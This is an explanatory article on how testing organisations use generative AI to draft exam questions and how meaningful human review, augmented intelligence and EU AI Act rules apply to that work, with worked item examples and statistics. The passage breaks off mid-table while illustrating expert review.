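# Human-in-the-Loop and Augmented-Intelligence Designs for Generative AI in Test Development

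## How a test question is made and what generative AI changes

Test development means deciding what an examination should measure, writing its questions, and trying them out before they count towards anyone's score. For most of the history of standardised testing, people wrote those questions one at a time. Testing organisations now also draft them with generative AI, software that produces new text or images from patterns in its training data. Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction* that most of this use is in large companies such as Duolingo, and that researchers and smaller test makers have so far made limited use of it.

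Most organisations that draft test questions with generative AI say that human experts stay in charge. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act or give approval before anyone uses an AI system's output. In an "augmented intelligence" design, the computer extends an expert's work, and the expert still makes the decisions that need judgement. How much such oversight can achieve depends on how a question is made and which of its properties an expert can check by reading it.

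### The parts of an item

Test makers call a question an item, and the word covers everything that belongs to it. Here is a short one for a test of everyday arithmetic:

> A shop prices a coat at £80. It cuts that price by 25%, then cuts the reduced price by a further 10%. How much does a customer pay for the coat?
>
> A. £26  B. £52  C. £54  D. £60

The text before the options is the stem. Option C is the key, or correct answer, because 25% off £80 leaves £60, and 10% off £60 leaves £54. The other options are distractors, each matching a particular mistake. A test taker who adds the percentages and takes off 35% gets £52. One who stops after the first discount gets £60, and one who works out the saving instead of the price gets £26.

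In medicine and law, the stem usually opens with a case and ends with the question. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2021) advises writers in its *Item-Writing Guide* to cover the options and check whether a knowledgeable reader could still answer. It also explains that distractors need not be wholly false. In one example, a man has had four days of spreading weakness after a respiratory infection, and the item asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome. All four distractors are somewhat likely too, but the item works because experts would agree that each is less likely than the key.

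Small changes of wording can break an item. Suppose the coat question had read "takes 25% off, then a further 10% off". A careful test taker could take both discounts as shares of the original £80 and defend £52 as the answer. The sentence is good English, but the item would have two correct answers, £54 and £52.

### From construct to test form

Before anyone writes an item, test makers define the construct, meaning the knowledge, skill or trait they want to measure, and turn it into a test plan. For the American nursing licence exam, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) repeats an analysis every three years of what newly qualified nurses do (*NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin*, 2026). The resulting plan sets the share of items for each area. For registered nurses, 13–19% cover drug and intravenous therapies and 6–12% cover psychosocial care. This stage alone can take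 years. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which produces exams for admitting lawyers across the United States, set up a task force in January 2018 for a three-year study of what new lawyers need to know. Its magazine, *The Bar Examiner* (2025), gave July 2026 as the date for the first sitting of the new exam.

Subject-matter experts then write the items. NCSBN uses nursing instructors as writers and a separate panel of practising nurses as reviewers. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) describes a longer process for the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a 200-question multiple-choice exam. Seven committees each cover one subject and have five to seven members, who are law professors, practising lawyers and judges. A member drafts an item, and one of four editors, all lawyers, queries and edits it. The drafter or the committee chair decides which edits to accept. The whole committee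 then reviews the item at one of its two meetings a year and can pass it, retire it or send it back for rewriting. After that, a practitioner and a professor from outside the committee judge whether the item tests a core concept in a realistic setting and is free of bias.

At this stage, bias mostly means unfamiliar content unrelated to the construct. Kane and Southwick (2019), both at NCBE, give the example of a contract for chandeliers. Depending on their background, some candidates may not know what a chandelier is, which has no bearing on how well they understand contracts. The American test maker ETS has required reviews of this kind since 1980, according to its *Fair Tests and Communications* (2022).

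An item that passes review goes to pretesting, in which real test takers answer it but it does not count towards their scores. The MBE had 10 such questions among its 200 in 2015 and has had 25 since February 2017, and candidates cannot tell which they are. Psychometricians, who specialize in the statistics of tests and need not know any law or nursing, take a leading part at this stage. They look at how many people answered correctly, how the strongest candidates did, and which distractors drew answers. They also look for differential item functioning, where people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. College Board's *ACCUPLACER Test Content*, on a college placement test, describes how measurement and content specialists review these results together and keep out items with poor statistics.

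Experienced writers cannot always predict accurately how hard an item will be without trying it out. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review from the University of Graz, covers studies in which experts estimated item difficulty. The correlation between their estimates and the measured difficulty ranged from .10 or lower to .80. Feedback from real data improved the estimates, but writers still had trouble with items they could not comfortably solve themselves.

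Test makers then assemble a form, the set of items that candidates will see. MBE editors and committee chairs choose items to fit the subject outline and statistical targets, and include some from earlier exams so that scores stay comparable across sittings. Each committee reviews the proposed set at two successive meetings to confirm that the law is current and the keys are right. After the exam but before NCBE calculates final scores, staff run a preliminary analysis, and committee members discuss any suspicious item by teleconference.

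All this makes items slow and expensive to produce. Center for Assessment's *Measure Twice, Cut Once When Developing Large-Scale Assessments* (2022) gives a minimum of three years for a large test, and The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* gives about three years for a single essay question, from first draft to use. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite a 2010 estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for each item that reaches operational use. They combine it with an estimate that a high-stakes adaptive test, in which the computer picks each question based on earlier answers, needs a bank of at least 2,000 items even if it has only 40 questions and is given twice a year. The bank would cost $3 million to $5 million, and its owners would have to keep refilling it as candidates learned the items.

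### Difficulty and discrimination

Pretesting relies mainly on two statistics, difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the proportion of test takers who answer an item correctly, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination is the correlation between the score on the item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the total score on the test. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a good item has a clearly positive value because people who do well on the whole test tend to get it right.

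The table shows invented results for eight people on three items from a 20-item test.

| Test taker | Total score | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difficulty** | | .75 | .88 | .38 |
| **Discrimination** | | .66 | .10 | −.46 |

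Six of the eight answered item X correctly, which gives 6/8 = .75. For an item with only right and wrong answers, the correlation simplifies to

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ is the mean total score of those who got the item right, M₀ the mean of those who got it wrong, s the standard deviation of all the total scores (3.94 here) and p the difficulty. On item X the means are 13.5 and 7.5, so r = 6/3.94 × √(.75 × .25) = .66. Item Y is so easy that it hardly separates anyone. On item Z the three people who answered correctly average 9.67 and the five who did not average 13.4, and the formula gives −.46. Weaker candidates did better on it than stronger ones. With eight people that could easily be chance, which is why real pretests use large samples.

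A negative discrimination value in a large sample usually means that something is wrong with the item. NBME gives two examples, comparing the top and bottom quarters of test takers. In the first, only 2% chose the keyed answer, 91% of the top quarter chose the same "wrong" option, and discrimination was −.21. This pattern is typical of an item with the wrong key, and changing the key raises the proportion correct to 76% and makes discrimination positive. In the second, discrimination was −.09 and the top quarter split almost evenly, with 43% choosing a distractor and 40% the key, which suggests that the item has two correct answers. The ambiguous version of the coat question might well produce a similar split between £52 and £54.

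NBME sends both items back to a content expert because the statistics alone can't show which answer is right. Good statistics don't prove that a key is correct either. If most strong candidates share a misconception with the person who wrote the key, their wrong answer will be marked right, and the item will appear to discriminate well between strong and weak candidates. In its *Statistical Standards*, NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, therefore asks for item review both before and after field tests.

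### Validity, and what reviewing items can support

Beyond whether each item works, there is the larger question of whether the scores mean what their users take them to mean. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement, is the main American reference. Its chapter on *Validity* defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a particular reading of the scores for a particular use. By this definition, a test is never valid in itself. A score on an arithmetic test might be good evidence that someone can handle shop prices but poor evidence that they are ready for an algebra course, so each claim needs its own argument.

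The argument breaks down into propositions. For a mathematics test that places students in an advanced course, the argument includes the propositions that certain skills are prerequisites for the course, that the test covers those skills, that unrelated abilities such as writing do not unduly affect the scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. Strong support for one proposition does not reduce the need to support the others.

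The *Validity* chapter describes several sources of evidence, and item review mainly supplies one of them, evidence from test content. Experts can judge whether an item belongs to the domain in the test plan, whether the chosen set represents that domain, and whether the key is right. They can also spot likely sources of irrelevant difficulty, such as vocabulary harder than the job requires, although the chapter treats these findings as leads for further investigation. Someone reading a single item is unlikely to notice that the test leaves out part of the construct. If an arithmetic test consisted entirely of excellent questions about discounts, a reviewer would have to see the whole set to find the gap.

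Other evidence has to come from test takers. To learn how people reach their answers, researchers question them or record their response times and eye movements. Reviewers can guess that a candidate will reason through the coat problem, but some may just try the options until one fits. Only response data can show a test's internal structure, meaning whether its items relate to one another as the construct implies. Response data are also needed to show whether scores relate to outside measures such as later grades or job performance. Consequences of using the test, such as teachers neglecting subjects it leaves out, may appear only after it has been in use for some time. An organisation that says experts approved every item has therefore offered content evidence, which any exam of knowledge needs, but it must still provide the other kinds.

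### How a language model drafts an item

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get an item, a user types an instruction, called a prompt, which might ask for a four-option question on successive discounts, for adults, with the key marked. The prompt can also include an entry from the test plan, style rules, sample items or a source text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the item is complete. Many current models also write out their working before giving a final answer, which helps when the key depends on a calculation. Gierl, Armoush and colleagues found in *The Future of Testing* that the ease of using OpenAI's GPT models can lead to items unfit for assessment, and that clear, specific instructions are essential. An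 older method, template-based generation, requires an expert to specify in advance which parts of an item may vary.

A finished draft must meet several separate requirements that are easy to mistake for one. The stem must be fluent, which a model learns most directly from its training because it has processed an enormous number of well-formed sentences and a great many exam questions. The key must be correct, and fluent writing does not guarantee that the arithmetic, law or medicine is right. Each distractor must be worse than the key on every fair reading of the stem, a condition that a four-option item has to meet three times. The distractors must also tempt people who lack the knowledge, and whether they do depends on the test takers, not on the subject.

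Human writers also find distractors hard to write. NBME tells them to begin with the correct answer and warns that parallel, plausible but incorrect options are more of a challenge. Part of the difficulty is that a distractor closer to the truth is more tempting but also more likely to be right. A capable model will seldom get the arithmetic of an £80 coat wrong, but it could still write "25% off, then a further 10% off", mark £54 as the key and offer £52 as a distractor. The stem would read well and the key would be correct, but the item would be faulty because £52 is also right if both discounts are taken from the original price.

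Generative AI reduces the time needed to draft a question. Suárez-Álvarez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jen and colleagues in which AI tools and a human teacher wrote reading-comprehension questions from middle-school materials. The tools needed a fraction of the teacher's time and produced material of comparable quality overall, though the teacher's questions were clearer, more relevant and closer to the learning objectives. Newer tools may well have narrowed the gap in quality, and their speed advantage is unlikely to have shrunk.

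Review does not speed up to match as long as people do it one item at a time. If a committee of six spends ten minutes on each draft, 1,000 drafts take 1,000 hours of expert time. The pool of experts is also small. The first part of The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams?* lists 65 volunteers on ten committees for all four of NCBE's exams. Pretesting capacity is limited as well. In 2015 each sitting of the MBE had room for 100 pretest questions, spread over different versions of the booklet, so 1,000 new items would have needed ten sittings, or five years. With today's 25 unscored questions per booklet and the same number of versions, they would need two years. Gierl and Lai wrote in 2013 that field testing thousands of new items from template-based generation is often not feasible. In most of the template-based projects that the *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic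 Item Generation* review examined on this point, 10 to 30% of the items that were tested dropped out because of poor statistics.

Drafting items with a model also changes who has thought about them before review begins. A law professor who writes a question has to settle its answer and decide why each of the other options fails. The editor, the committee and the outside readers then add their judgements to the professor's. A model's draft looks just as finished when it reaches these reviewers, but no qualified person has yet worked through its options. Unless the organisation assigns someone to do that from scratch, the item will receive one fewer expert judgement than a human-written item.

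## What "augmented intelligence" and "human in the loop" mean

The two terms are more useful if "human in the loop" refers to when a person has to act and "augmented intelligence" refers to which decisions that person makes. A testing organisation that drafts items with a model can ask an expert to work through every option, ask for a quick yes or no, or wait for the statistics once candidates have answered. Under a looser definition, "human in the loop" could describe any of these, and perhaps "augmented intelligence" could too.

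### Who has to act, and when

A human in the loop must act on a draft or approve it before anyone uses it, so one way to recognise such a process is to check what happens when that person does nothing. If a model writes the faulty version of the coat question, in which both £54 and £52 are defensible, and the reviewer is ill that week, the question can't be used until someone reviews it.

| Arrangement | The person's task | If the person does nothing |
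|---|---|---|
| Full automation | None once the system is running | The item enters the exam |
| Human in the loop | Approve, edit or reject each item before use | The item stays out |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Watch the flow of items and stop bad ones | The item enters the exam |
| Approval after the fact | Judge items that candidates have already answered | The item has been in the exam and counts |

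Monitoring may be enough for a bank of practice questions, where one bad item does little harm. Approval after a test is given can still protect scores if it comes before results are released, as when bar exam committees discuss suspicious items by teleconference, but it can't restore the time candidates spent choosing between two correct answers.

Researchers usually use "human oversight" to mean something broader than a human in the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Everything in the table except full automation could qualify. The paper distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which reviews many outputs and changes the system that produced them. A law professor who rejects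 a draft is doing real-time oversight. A psychometrician who notices that almost no test takers choose a model's distractors, and rewrites the prompt, is doing systemic oversight. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contract terms, such as the authorship clause in California's contract with Kaplan for bar exam questions. An organisation could do systemic and compliance oversight well without having a human in the loop for any particular item.

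### Which decisions the expert keeps

The term "augmented intelligence" came into test development with a technology older than language models. In *Augmented Intelligence in Test Development*, Lai and Gierl take their definition from a 2017 paper by Zheng and colleagues, in which augmented intelligence concerns how computer systems can extend people's cognitive abilities and so improve their performance. The full name they give is "human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence", which may help explain why people now use the two terms interchangeably.

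In augmented intelligence, the expert's decisions about an item include what to test, which answer is right, why each distractor is wrong and whether the wording is fair. The computer does work that follows from those decisions or that the expert can check. A process can have a human in the loop without being augmented intelligence. If a clerk must press "approve" before an item enters the bank, a human is in the loop, but the computer is not extending anyone's expertise. Conversely, an expert might write rules that settle the answer to every item, and software might then produce hundreds of items that nobody reads one by one, which is roughly how template-based generation works. The expert has made all the decisions that matter but was in the loop only for the rules.

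### The template method

Gierl and Lai describe template-based generation in three steps. First, test development specialists build an item model, usually from an existing "parent" item, by marking the parts that may vary, called elements. Second, they list the values each element can take and the constraints on which values may occur together. Third, software assembles every combination that the constraints allow.

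A small arithmetic example shows the division of work. The item model is:

> A train covers [120, 180, 240] km in [2, 3, 4] hours. What is its average speed?

The expert defines the key as distance divided by time, and adds the rule that the speed may not exceed 90 km/h, because the question is about a slow local train. Three distances and three times make nine combinations, with these keys in km/h:

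| | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **120 km** | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| **180 km** | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| **240 km** | 120 (excluded) | 80 | 60 |

The rule removes one combination, and the software writes the other eight items. The expert can check them by checking one sentence, six numbers, one formula and one rule. This saves little work with eight items, but ten distances and ten times would give up to 100 items with the same formula and rule.

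Mistakes multiply in the same way. If the expert enters the key as distance times time, all eight keys are wrong, though checking any one item would reveal the mistake. Some mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the expert adds "half the distance" as a distractor. It equals the key for the two journeys of two hours, but is wrong, as intended, for the six journeys of three or four hours. A reviewer who looked only at the longer journeys would miss the fault, so the expert has to think about what each rule produces across the whole range of values.

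Gierl and Lai's example comes from a medical licensing exam and concerns hernias. Two practising physicians, both experienced item writers, looked at an existing item and described the information they would use to solve it. Their description became a "cognitive model" of four hernia types and the findings that go with each. One constraint ties a trapped hernia without symptoms to a history of months or years, so the software should never generate an item that gives this type of hernia to a patient whose lump appeared two hours ago. The simple version of the model produced 256 items, which matches the number of combinations of eight ages, two sexes, four locations and four hernia types, so most of the variety has little to do with the medical reasoning.

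Test developers noticed the sameness, and Gierl and Lai report that some call such items "clones" or "Franken-items". Their remedy is a layered model, which also varies the sentences and the final question. It produced 16,384 items. But an error in a model can spread to many items. In the layered model as printed, one of the alternative final questions is about the best prognosis, although all four options are treatments. Every item with that question would have the same mismatch, and correcting that one line in the model would fix them all.

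Writing the constraints can take more work than writing the item model. Lai and Gierl describe how earlier versions needed long logical statements, so a content expert designed the model and a programmer generated the items. They replaced the statements with a grid of ones and zeros that shows whether each pair of values may appear together. The software keeps an item only if every pair in it has a one. The train table is a grid of this kind with a single zero, for 240 km and 2 hours. Experts can fill in the grid by ticking boxes, so they no longer need a programmer, and Lai and Gierl consider this a crucial step towards augmented intelligence. In one of their examples, on English verb forms, the constraints left 83 of 5,832 possible combinations. Because the grid only checks pairs, it can't fully handle a constraint that depends on three values at once. For example, if the train also made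 one, two or three long stops, whether its running speed was plausible would depend on the distance, the time and the number of stops together.

### Why a language model's drafts need a different check

An expert's rules determine what a template produces, whereas a prompt only influences what a language model produces. If an expert prompts a model for eight questions about trains with a maximum speed of 90 km/h, the questions may well all stay within that limit, but the prompt doesn't guarantee it. One draft might have the wrong key, another two correct options, and another a train that arrives before it leaves. Faults can also recur across drafts, for example when a model relies on a legal rule that has since changed, but nobody can find every fault by inspecting a formula.

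Suppose a model writes 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty. An expert who reads 50 of them at random has about a 60% chance of finding no fault. Such a result would be evidence that faults are fairly rare, which may be good enough for practice questions, but no expert would have checked the other 950 items. For a licensing exam in which one question can decide whether someone passes, "human in the loop" has to mean that a person checks each item or that the items depend on rules a person has checked.

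Templates are not a general substitute, because they suit content that an expert can break down into values and constraints, such as a calculation or a diagnosis from a set of findings. A template for questions about a particular essay's argument would be harder to write. Gierl and Lai also point out that generated items still need field testing, or a statistical method for predicting how they will perform, because the rules don't establish an item's difficulty with certainty.

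### When the model drafts the template

Some researchers have tried to combine the two methods by having a language model write the template. Kıyak and Kononowicz (2025), in *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation*, set up a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for this in February 2024. The expert gives the model a parent item and says which phrases should vary. The model replaces them with placeholders, and the expert picks two or more of the answer options as the possible keys. The model then generates candidate values for each placeholder and labels each value with the diagnosis it supports. The expert reviews the whole template, preferably with colleagues, and enters it into non-AI software, which generates the items.

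One of Kıyak and Kononowicz's two examples asks whether a patient has a common cold or influenza. Its four elements (cough, body aches, duration and temperature) have three values each, which makes 81 combinations. The model assigned each of the 12 values to one of the two illnesses, so the expert can check 12 judgements instead of 81 possible patients. If the software keeps only patients whose four findings all point to the same illness, 10 items remain, eight for influenza and two for a cold. Kıyak and Kononowicz suggest that an expert might delete one value, a temperature of 37.5 to 38°C, to make the correct answers more evident. Deleting it would remove four of the 10 items.

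The other example, on allergic reactions, has a problem that a hurried reviewer could miss. The model listed some findings, such as generalised hives with sweating and palpitations, as supporting both possible diagnoses. Each item's answer therefore depends on its remaining findings, and the expert would have to confirm that they are strong enough to distinguish between the diagnoses.

Drafting each template took less than 10 minutes, compared with the hours reported in earlier work. Kıyak and Kononowicz conclude that even minimal human oversight can be sufficient for this task, though elsewhere in the paper they call for rigorous oversight. Their study can't show which is right, because they made only two templates, had nobody rate the resulting items and tried none on students. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was and would probably make fewer mistakes in such a template.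 The study does show a change in the expert's job, which Kıyak and Kononowicz describe as a move from creating the models to reviewing what the AI has written. This can still be augmented intelligence if the expert decides whether each of those 12 judgements is correct. If the expert only skims them, a wrong judgement will be repeated across the item bank, just as a human's mistake would.

### Conditions for effective oversight

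A person can meet the definition of a human in the loop and still be of no use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, which is the ability to change the relevant outcome. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through, and fatigue or a dull job can prevent this. Finally, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk.

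Sterz and colleagues treat all this as a matter of degree, with different settings needing different amounts of each. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An organisation therefore can't fairly blame a reviewer for a bad item if it withheld the knowledge or authority the reviewer needed to stop that item. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which gives outsiders an illusion of human control.

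The conditions help with cases that the two definitions leave unclear, such as an expert who writes a detailed prompt but never sees the items. The prompt may contain a great deal of expertise, including the learning objective, the style rules and several common misconceptions to use as distractors. But no person has to act between the model's output and its use, so there is no human in the loop. The expert has some causal power through the prompt but no epistemic access to the drafts. Someone who writes an item template may not read the items either, but can work out from the template's rules what every item will contain, which is not possible with a prompt.

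A psychometrician who must approve the legal content of a bar exam question before it can proceed is in the loop. But even with the authority to reject the question, the time to read it and the intention to get it right, the psychometrician lacks epistemic access. Someone without legal training can see that the options are parallel and the grammar is sound, but usually can't tell whether a second option is also correct under the law. Sterz and colleagues list domain expertise among the factors that improve epistemic access, and give the example of physicians, who are better at noticing a wrong diagnosis if they have more experience with the disease. The same psychometrician would be qualified to approve the statistical analysis of a pretest, so a claim of expert review should say which expert reviewed which property of the item.

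An organisation can prevent even a qualified reviewer from reviewing properly. A law professor who receives 1,000 drafts for a single eight-hour day has just under 29 seconds for each. That might be enough to notice a spelling mistake, but hardly enough to solve a legal problem and check four answer options. Sterz and colleagues count time pressure as a threat to both epistemic access and causal power. They also describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the overseer make a difference. If the exam needs 200 questions, only 200 drafts exist and the printing date is fixed, the "reject" button is probably a pseudo-option. Such a process formally has a human in the loop, but its results may differ little from those of full automation.

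Less obvious pressures can have a similar effect. A reviewer who must write a report on every rejection, but can approve with one click, has a reason to approve. A reviewer who is also responsible for delivering the items on time has conflicting duties, which Sterz and colleagues say can lead to intentions that don't fit the oversight role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that more motivating and satisfying work may make suitable intentions more likely. For item review, that could mean asking experts to improve questions as well as pass or fail them.

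Review can fail even under ideal conditions. Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by the overseer's situation, so a well-qualified, motivated and well-rested reviewer could meet their conditions and still overlook the second correct answer in the coat question. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, meaning whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A test maker needs both kinds of information. Checking the conditions can rule out a review process before anyone uses it, but only counting the faults that reviewers catch and miss can show how well it performs.

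### What professional standards and the law require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* date from 2014, before language models could draft usable items, and their publishers have begun a revision. Under the 2014 edition, test developers should document how they develop, review and try out items. The review should include empirical analysis, expert judges or both, and developers who use expert judges should record the judges' qualifications, experience, training and instructions. The edition does not require a person to approve each item. But if a psychometrician had judged the legal content of a test, for example, a test maker that followed the edition would have to disclose this, and readers could decide whether that judge was qualified.

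The *Standards* are not law, although regulators and courts may refer to them. Guidance from the Association of Test Publishers, an industry body, is also voluntary. The responsible-AI standards that Duolingo published in 2025 for its English test are voluntary too, and the company can change them.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they are in use. Sterz and colleagues explain that this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that the company providing a system must identify suitable oversight measures. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's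 output without enough checking. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing an output. Article 14 requires a human in the loop in the strict sense for only one use, remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, monitoring with the power to intervene could be enough if it suits the risk.

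None of this applies to examinations yet. The high-risk rules for education were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to education and the other uses in the Act's Annex III. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state examination board could therefore face obligations for an old system that a private test maker would not.

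### Whether drafting items is a high-risk use

Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Writing questions is not among them. On a plain reading, a tool that drafts questions doesn't evaluate anyone, since it needs no information about any student and produces no grade.

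The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, partly support this reading. They describe the list as exhaustive and limit "evaluating learning outcomes" to systems whose evaluation feeds into a final decision, such as a grade that counts. But they also give the example of a tool that checks a teacher's exam for grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the marking scheme. The draft places this tool within the high-risk use, then exempts it because it only improves work that a person has already completed. This suggests that a tool that writes exams would probably fall within the high-risk use too.

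The reasons for that exemption don't apply to a drafting tool. The Commission exempts the checker because it doesn't change the exam's core content, difficulty or educational intent, whereas a model that writes the stem, key and distractors supplies the core content and affects the difficulty. A different exemption, for preparatory tasks, fits better. The draft applies it to a tool that generates questions and topics for an educator to use when judging whether a student is ready for a course, because the tool makes no decision about the student. An item-drafting system whose output goes to experts and then to pretesting before it enters an exam seems at least as preparatory. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the provider of an exempt system must still document its reasoning.

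So a tool that only drafts items is probably either outside the list or exempt. But the draft guidelines treat linked components as one system when their joint output influences decisions about individuals, so a product that also marks the answers and places students in courses could be high-risk as a whole. The exemptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, which might matter for an adaptive product that writes each new question from a detailed record of the learner.

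A provider can't take an AI system out of the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. Still, having a reviewer may help to show that the system's task is preparatory. The Commission says that the examples in the guidelines are not exhaustive and may change.

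The education entries cover only systems used in, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions. The draft reads this broadly enough to include adult education, but a licensing exam run by a professional regulator may not be covered. Tests for job applicants, including personality scales, come under the employment entries, which cover evaluating candidates. In the closest example there, a system that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already defined is exempt, but one that generates the required qualifications itself is high-risk. By analogy, an employer would have a stronger case for exemption if an expert chose the traits a hiring test measures and the model only worded the questions than if the model also chose the traits.

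## What experts do at each stage of item creation

Experts begin by deciding what a test should measure, and reading finished drafts is only one of their later tasks. The table shows nine stages an item goes through in a programme that uses a language model for drafting. For each stage, the last column gives a fault that is fairly easy to correct then but hard to correct afterwards.

| Stage | The expert decides | The model or software | Record | Fault that becomes costly later |
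|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | What the scores should mean | No part | Definition, with reasons | A missing skill, which no item will then test |
| Specification | Content, level and format | No part, or suggests wording | Test plan | Good items that test the wrong skill |
| Sources and sample items | What the drafts should imitate | Imitates it | The samples and their origin | A flaw in one sample that spreads to many drafts |
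| Prompts | Whether trial drafts fit the plan | Writes the trial drafts | Each version of the prompt | A recurring fault that reviewers must fix draft by draft |
| Content review | Whether the key is right and the distractors wrong | Supplies the draft | Each reviewer's verdict and reasons | A second correct answer, which wastes a pretest |
| Editing | The final wording | May suggest wording | Text before and after | A change of meaning that nobody rechecks |
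| Pretesting | Whether to keep, change or drop the item | Calculates the statistics | Responses and statistics | A faulty item that counts towards scores |
| Form assembly | Whether the whole set is balanced | Selects items by rule | The form and its approvals | A gap in coverage that affects everyone who takes the form |
| Monitoring | When to retire the item | Flags unusual changes | Use and difficulty over time | A leaked item, which nobody can make secret again |

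Two English tests used in university admissions, ETS's TOEFL iBT and Duolingo's Duolingo English Test, show how large organisations divide this work. Duolingo calls its production system the "Item Factory" because it borrows design ideas from automated manufacturing.

### From construct to prompt

ETS introduced a new version of the TOEFL in January 2026. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the new test's construct as both a handful of basic skills that predict overall proficiency, such as vocabulary and word order, and the ability to communicate in academic and daily life. The tasks came from studies for an earlier ETS test. In one of them, 570 learners tried out speaking and writing tasks, and ETS dropped several task types that were hard to deliver or score.

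Duolingo (2025) describes similar work in its technical manual. Language-testing specialists design each type of task and compare versions of it in randomised trials during the free practice test. In separate studies, volunteers think aloud as they answer so researchers can check whether the volunteers are using the intended skills. But Duolingo gathers this evidence for a type of task and may then generate thousands of items of that type, so it has to assume the later items work like the ones the volunteers saw.

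Once the specification is settled, experts choose texts and items for the model to imitate, and a few samples can influence a very large bank. *The interactive reading task* (Attali, Runge and colleagues, 2022) describes a Duolingo pilot that used OpenAI's GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, to generate more than 14,000 passages. The model was given three to five sample passages at a time, each set from one of three genres. If one of the samples had required knowledge of the rules of baseball, many of the new passages might have had the same problem.

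Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* that machine learning and assessment scientists develop Duolingo's prompts together. They also call the prompt writers "subject-matter experts" in machine learning, whereas the manual calls them AI engineers. The quality of oversight of the prompts therefore depends on how much the assessment scientists contribute. Duolingo later revises the prompts using reviewers' comments, weekly research discussions and surveys of test takers. Burstein and colleagues don't report how much these revisions reduce the number of faulty drafts.

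An invented item shows why the prompt deserves an expert's attention. Suppose a team is building a test of everyday statistics for adults, and its statistician writes this entry in the test plan:

> The item should test whether people can choose a suitable measure of the typical value when one value is extreme. It should be moderately difficult, have four options, and require no calculation. The setting should be familiar to adults in any country.

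The person who writes the prompt shortens this to "a multiple-choice question on averages, with one extreme value". The model drafts:

> Five analysts at an investment bank receive bonuses of £4,000, £5,000, £5,000, £6,000 and £80,000. What is the mean bonus?
>
> A. £5,000  B. £16,000  C. £20,000  D. £80,000

The key is C, which is correct. A reviewer who saw only the item could reasonably approve it, but it tests whether people can calculate a mean, and the plan asks whether they know when not to use one. Rewriting this draft would leave the same fault in the rest of the batch, so the statistician has the full entry put back into the prompt. The next draft is closer:

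> Five analysts at an investment bank receive bonuses of £4,000, £5,000, £5,000, £6,000 and £80,000. Which average best describes a typical bonus?
>
> A. The mean
> B. The median, because one very large bonus barely affects it
> C. The mode
> D. The range

The model marks B as the key. This draft tests the right skill and can go to the reviewers.

### Review and editing

The reviewers find several faults in it, and one of their own corrections introduces another.

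| Reviewer | Objection | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | The mode, or most common value, is also £5,000, so C is as good an answer as B. The range isn't an average at all. | Replaces the mode with the largest bonus and asks "which figure" instead of "which average" |
| Editor | Only the key comes with a reason, so it stands out. | Gives every option a reason of similar length |
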